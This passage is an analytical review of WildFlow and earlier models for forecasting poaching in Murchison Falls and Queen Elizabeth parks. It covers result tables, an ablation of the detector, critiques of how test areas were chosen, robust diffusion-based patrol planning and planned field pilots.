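Kong and colleagues used monthly records from Murchison Falls for 2014 to 2021 and from Queen Elizabeth for 2011 to 2016. For each test year, they trained the models on the three years before it. The models predicted whether rangers would find any illegal activity in a cell in a given month, given the patrols that took place. All used the same simple detector and differed only in how they predicted the hidden poaching. The table shows AUPR for WildFlow and four of its six rivals.

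| Test | Logistic regression | Gaussian process | Graph network | Diffusion model | WildFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, 2017 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.374 |
| Murchison Falls, 2018 | 0.344 | 0.308 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.377 |
| Murchison Falls, 2019 | 0.406 | 0.359 | 0.526 | 0.362 | 0.409 |
| Murchison Falls, 2020 | 0.421 | 0.401 | 0.366 | 0.439 | 0.473 |
| Murchison Falls, 2021 | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.430 | 0.342 | 0.423 |
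| Average | 0.367 | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.347 | 0.411 |
| Queen Elizabeth, 2014 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| Queen Elizabeth, 2015 | 0.180 | 0.156 | 0.111 | 0.162 | 0.201 |
| Queen Elizabeth, 2016 | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.238 | 0.201 | 0.299 |
| Average | 0.186 | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.155 | 0.205 |

The other two comparison models were an ordinary neural network that treats each cell separately, and a transformer, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The neural network averaged 0.349 in Murchison Falls and 0.167 in Queen Elizabeth, and the transformer averaged 0.343 and 0.164.

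WildFlow's average score was 7% above that of the next-best model in Murchison Falls and 10% above it in Queen Elizabeth. It scored below the graph network in three of the eight years. The gap was narrow in 2021 but wide in Murchison Falls in 2019, when the transformer, at 0.475, also scored higher than WildFlow.

The 7% lead is weak evidence. In Murchison Falls, the yearly difference between WildFlow and the graph network ranged from −0.117 to +0.117, so the average lead of 0.027 could easily be chance. Kong and colleagues report standard deviations, but these appear to reflect only differences between training runs of the same model, not the much larger variation between years. WildFlow's lead over logistic regression is more convincing, because it scored higher in seven of the eight years, and by 0.044 on average in Murchison Falls.

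The scores also apply to only a small part of each park. Each month, the researchers picked the 20 cells with the most recorded poaching and added adjacent cells until each group had up to 25. The groups cover at most 500 cells, or about 11% of Murchison Falls and 20% of Queen Elizabeth. The paper does not give the share of positives among these cells, so readers can't tell how far an AUPR of 0.411 is above the score from random guessing.

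Kong and colleagues call these areas historically high-risk, but they seem to have chosen them from each month's own finds. If they did so in the test years too, they used information that a forecaster would not have. Choosing areas this way could also favour some models over others. A group that grows outward from a cell with many finds is more likely to have poaching near its centre. A network that uses the links between cells might learn this from the group's shape, but logistic regression could not, because it treats each cell separately.

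### What the retest says about older methods

Logistic regression beat the Gaussian process in both parks and in seven of the eight years. In Queen Elizabeth it came second to WildFlow. Kong and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that simple models are less likely to fit the noise in small data sets.

Logistic regression had done badly in the tests of CAPTURE and INTERCEPT. The 2025 version improved on a plain regression by including past patrol effort in neighbouring cells and adding a detection layer. Combining a logistic attack layer with a detection layer makes it close to CAPTURE's design, but without the dependence on past attacks. CAPTURE's basic structure may therefore have been better than its reputation after INTERCEPT, and much of the trouble may have come from details such as its detection formula.

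The retest included no decision trees, so it does not show whether Kar and colleagues were right to prefer them. It also did not test the deployed version of PAWS, which uses iWare-E to combine many Gaussian processes trained on records filtered by patrol effort. The retest used a single Gaussian process that summarised the records through a limited number of representative points. In Xu and colleagues' tests, filtering by patrol effort clearly improved the Gaussian processes' scores in both parks. The detector in the 2025 retest may have some of the same effect, so it is hard to guess how iWare-E would have ranked.

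The simple rule of flagging cells with past finds, which had beaten INTERCEPT in 2016, was also missing.

### What the detector is worth

Kong and colleagues ran an ablation for Murchison Falls, removing one part of a model to see how much it contributes. The table gives averages over the five test years, with logistic regression for comparison.

| Version | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| WildFlow | 0.411 |
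| WildFlow without the linear start | 0.372 |
| Logistic regression with a detector | 0.367 |
| WildFlow without the detector | 0.297 |

Removing the detector cut the score by 28%, nearly three times the effect of removing the linear start. Logistic regression with a detector beat WildFlow without one in all five years, so in this test including a detector mattered more than choosing an advanced model of poaching. Without the linear start, the flow had no linear model to correct and scored only 0.005 more than logistic regression.

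The gain from the detector probably overstates the value of correcting for missed snares. The current month's patrol effort enters WildFlow's forecasts only through the detector, so removing the detector presumably also removed the information about how far rangers walked and how often they visited. That information helps to predict finds whether or not the model accounts realistically for missed snares. A fairer comparison would give the version without a detector the same patrol data as ordinary features.

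Kong and colleagues also looked at where WildFlow improved most on logistic regression. In Murchison Falls, the 10% of cells with the largest gains were closer to patrol posts than the typical cell and had more patrol effort around them. The researchers suggest that the flow captures the displacement of poachers from patrolled areas. But rangers also find more in heavily patrolled areas, and either model can incur a large penalty on a find. The cells where WildFlow did worst relative to logistic regression might be in the same places, but the analysis does not cover them.

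### Diffusion models of attackers

In March 2025, five months before WildFlow, the same group published *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a patrol planner that uses a diffusion model. They trained the model on monthly records from Murchison Falls for 2010 to 2021. Given the patrol effort, the model generates possible maps of how many snares poachers set in each cell. The planner then looks for a randomised patrol plan that still works well if the model is somewhat wrong.

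"Somewhat wrong" has an exact meaning here. The true distribution of attacks may differ from the learned one up to a fixed limit of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. An imaginary opponent called nature chooses the distribution within that limit that is worst for the rangers. To do so, it multiplies the probability of each attack map by

exp(−γU)

where *U* is the number of animals that survive that attack under the rangers' plan, and γ sets how pessimistic the planner is. Suppose the learned model gives an 80% chance that poachers go north and a 20% chance that they go south. The table shows the surviving animals, with γ at 0.05 in the last column.

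| Plan | Poachers go north | Poachers go south | Expected, learned model | Expected, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate patrols in the north | 90 | 60 | 84 | 74 |
| Spread patrols out | 80 | 75 | 79 | 79 |

In the worst case for the first plan, the chance of an attack in the south rises from 20% to 53%. Planning that relies on the model's predictions concentrates patrols, while robust planning spreads them out.

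The software finds its plan with a method called double oracle, which starts with one patrol plan and one distribution of attacks. It then repeatedly adds the best plan against the distributions so far and the distribution that is worst for the plans so far, and works out how often each side should use each of its options.

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* makes several questionable assumptions about attackers. It plans for the worst outcome for the rangers, but poachers want meat or money, so the worst case may be an attack that no poacher would choose. The learned behaviour depends on the previous month's patrols, but the method plans one month at a time and so ignores any deterrence in later months. It also treats the recorded finds as if they were all the attacks. Planning for the worst case does not fully solve this, because the worst case can only reweight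 attacks that are possible under the learned model. If the model rules out snares in a cell because rangers never found any, the worst case has none there either.

In tests, the robust plans reduced average regret by 62% to 74% compared with plans that trusted the diffusion model completely. The researchers calculated these results with an assumed formula for the animals left in a cell,

N₀eʳ − α exp(ψz − θx)

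with a minimum of zero. Here N₀ is the initial number of animals, *r* their growth rate, *z* the number of snares and *x* the patrol effort, while α, ψ and θ are constants. (This ψ has nothing to do with WildFlow's scores.) In a cell with no snares and no patrols, the formula still subtracts α animals, and patrolling that cell saves some of them. The plans therefore get some credit for protecting animals from poachers who are not there.

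The diffusion model's forecasts were only slightly better than those of older models. Its mean squared error was 23.46, compared with 24.21 for a Gaussian process and 24.40 for linear regression. The typical error was therefore about 4.8 recorded incidents per cell per month for the diffusion model and 4.9 for the other two. In the WildFlow tests, which added landscape features and a detector, diffusion did worse than logistic regression in both parks. Kong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and to the amount of data that diffusion models need.

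### Announced pilots and other work in 2026

Kong and colleagues plan to test WildFlow in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park, Nigeria. Rangers will patrol areas of high, medium and low predicted risk without knowing which is which, and the researchers intend to keep patrol effort similar in all three. That would avoid the main problem with the iWare-E trial in Murchison Falls, where rangers walked much further in the high-risk cells.

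The pilots will use areas that rangers have seldom patrolled. This prevents the model from simply repeating what rangers already know, but the historical scores came from cells with the most recorded poaching, so they are a poor guide to the pilots' results.

Kong, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Saving Wildlife with Generative AI*, their slides for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, that they were still looking for partners for a field test. The version of the WildFlow paper that Kong and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 also describes field tests as future work. No results from a field test appear to have come out by early December 2026.

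A new source of data may eventually help more than a new model. Charles Emogor, one of WildFlow's developers, has given 120 handheld GPS devices to hunters in Nigeria, some of whom use Cross River park. The devices record where the hunters go and where they catch animals (Emogor 2025, *How can we … use machine learning to enhance anti-poaching measures?*). These records would not depend on what rangers find, and comparing them with the tracks of ranger patrols could show how hunters react to rangers. However, the hunters who agree to carry a device may not be typical, and may behave differently while carrying it. Emogor also wants to measure how much food and income hunters would lose if patrols became more effective.

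*Predicting snaring hotspots in Murchison Falls, Uganda* describes another group's project in the same park, with the University of Cumbria and the Airbus Foundation as partners. Game theorists still study patrols without using poaching records. For example, *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) tests a planning method on a wildlife game with ten targets, where a formula sets the attacker's payoffs.

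*Catching needles in haystacks* (Pickles, 2026), which comes from outside this research network, describes a decade of patrols in 1,200 square kilometres of Malaysian mountain forest, an important area for tigers. Rangers there adopted a method that ranks patrol routes by how poachers use the terrain and tracks how long ago each route was last patrolled. They first look for signs that a poaching team has entered the forest, then search a smaller area for its camp. With the same number of patrol teams, the share of active incursions they detected rose from 16% to 50%, and their success in locating camps rose from 20% to 56%.

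These are before-and-after figures, so better-trained rangers or changes in the poachers' behaviour could explain part of the improvement. The method is also used to find teams of people living in the forest, who may leave more signs than a lone villager setting snares. Still, the gains are large for a method based on search theory and knowledge of how poachers work, and a field trial of WildFlow could usefully compare it with a similar ranking by experts.
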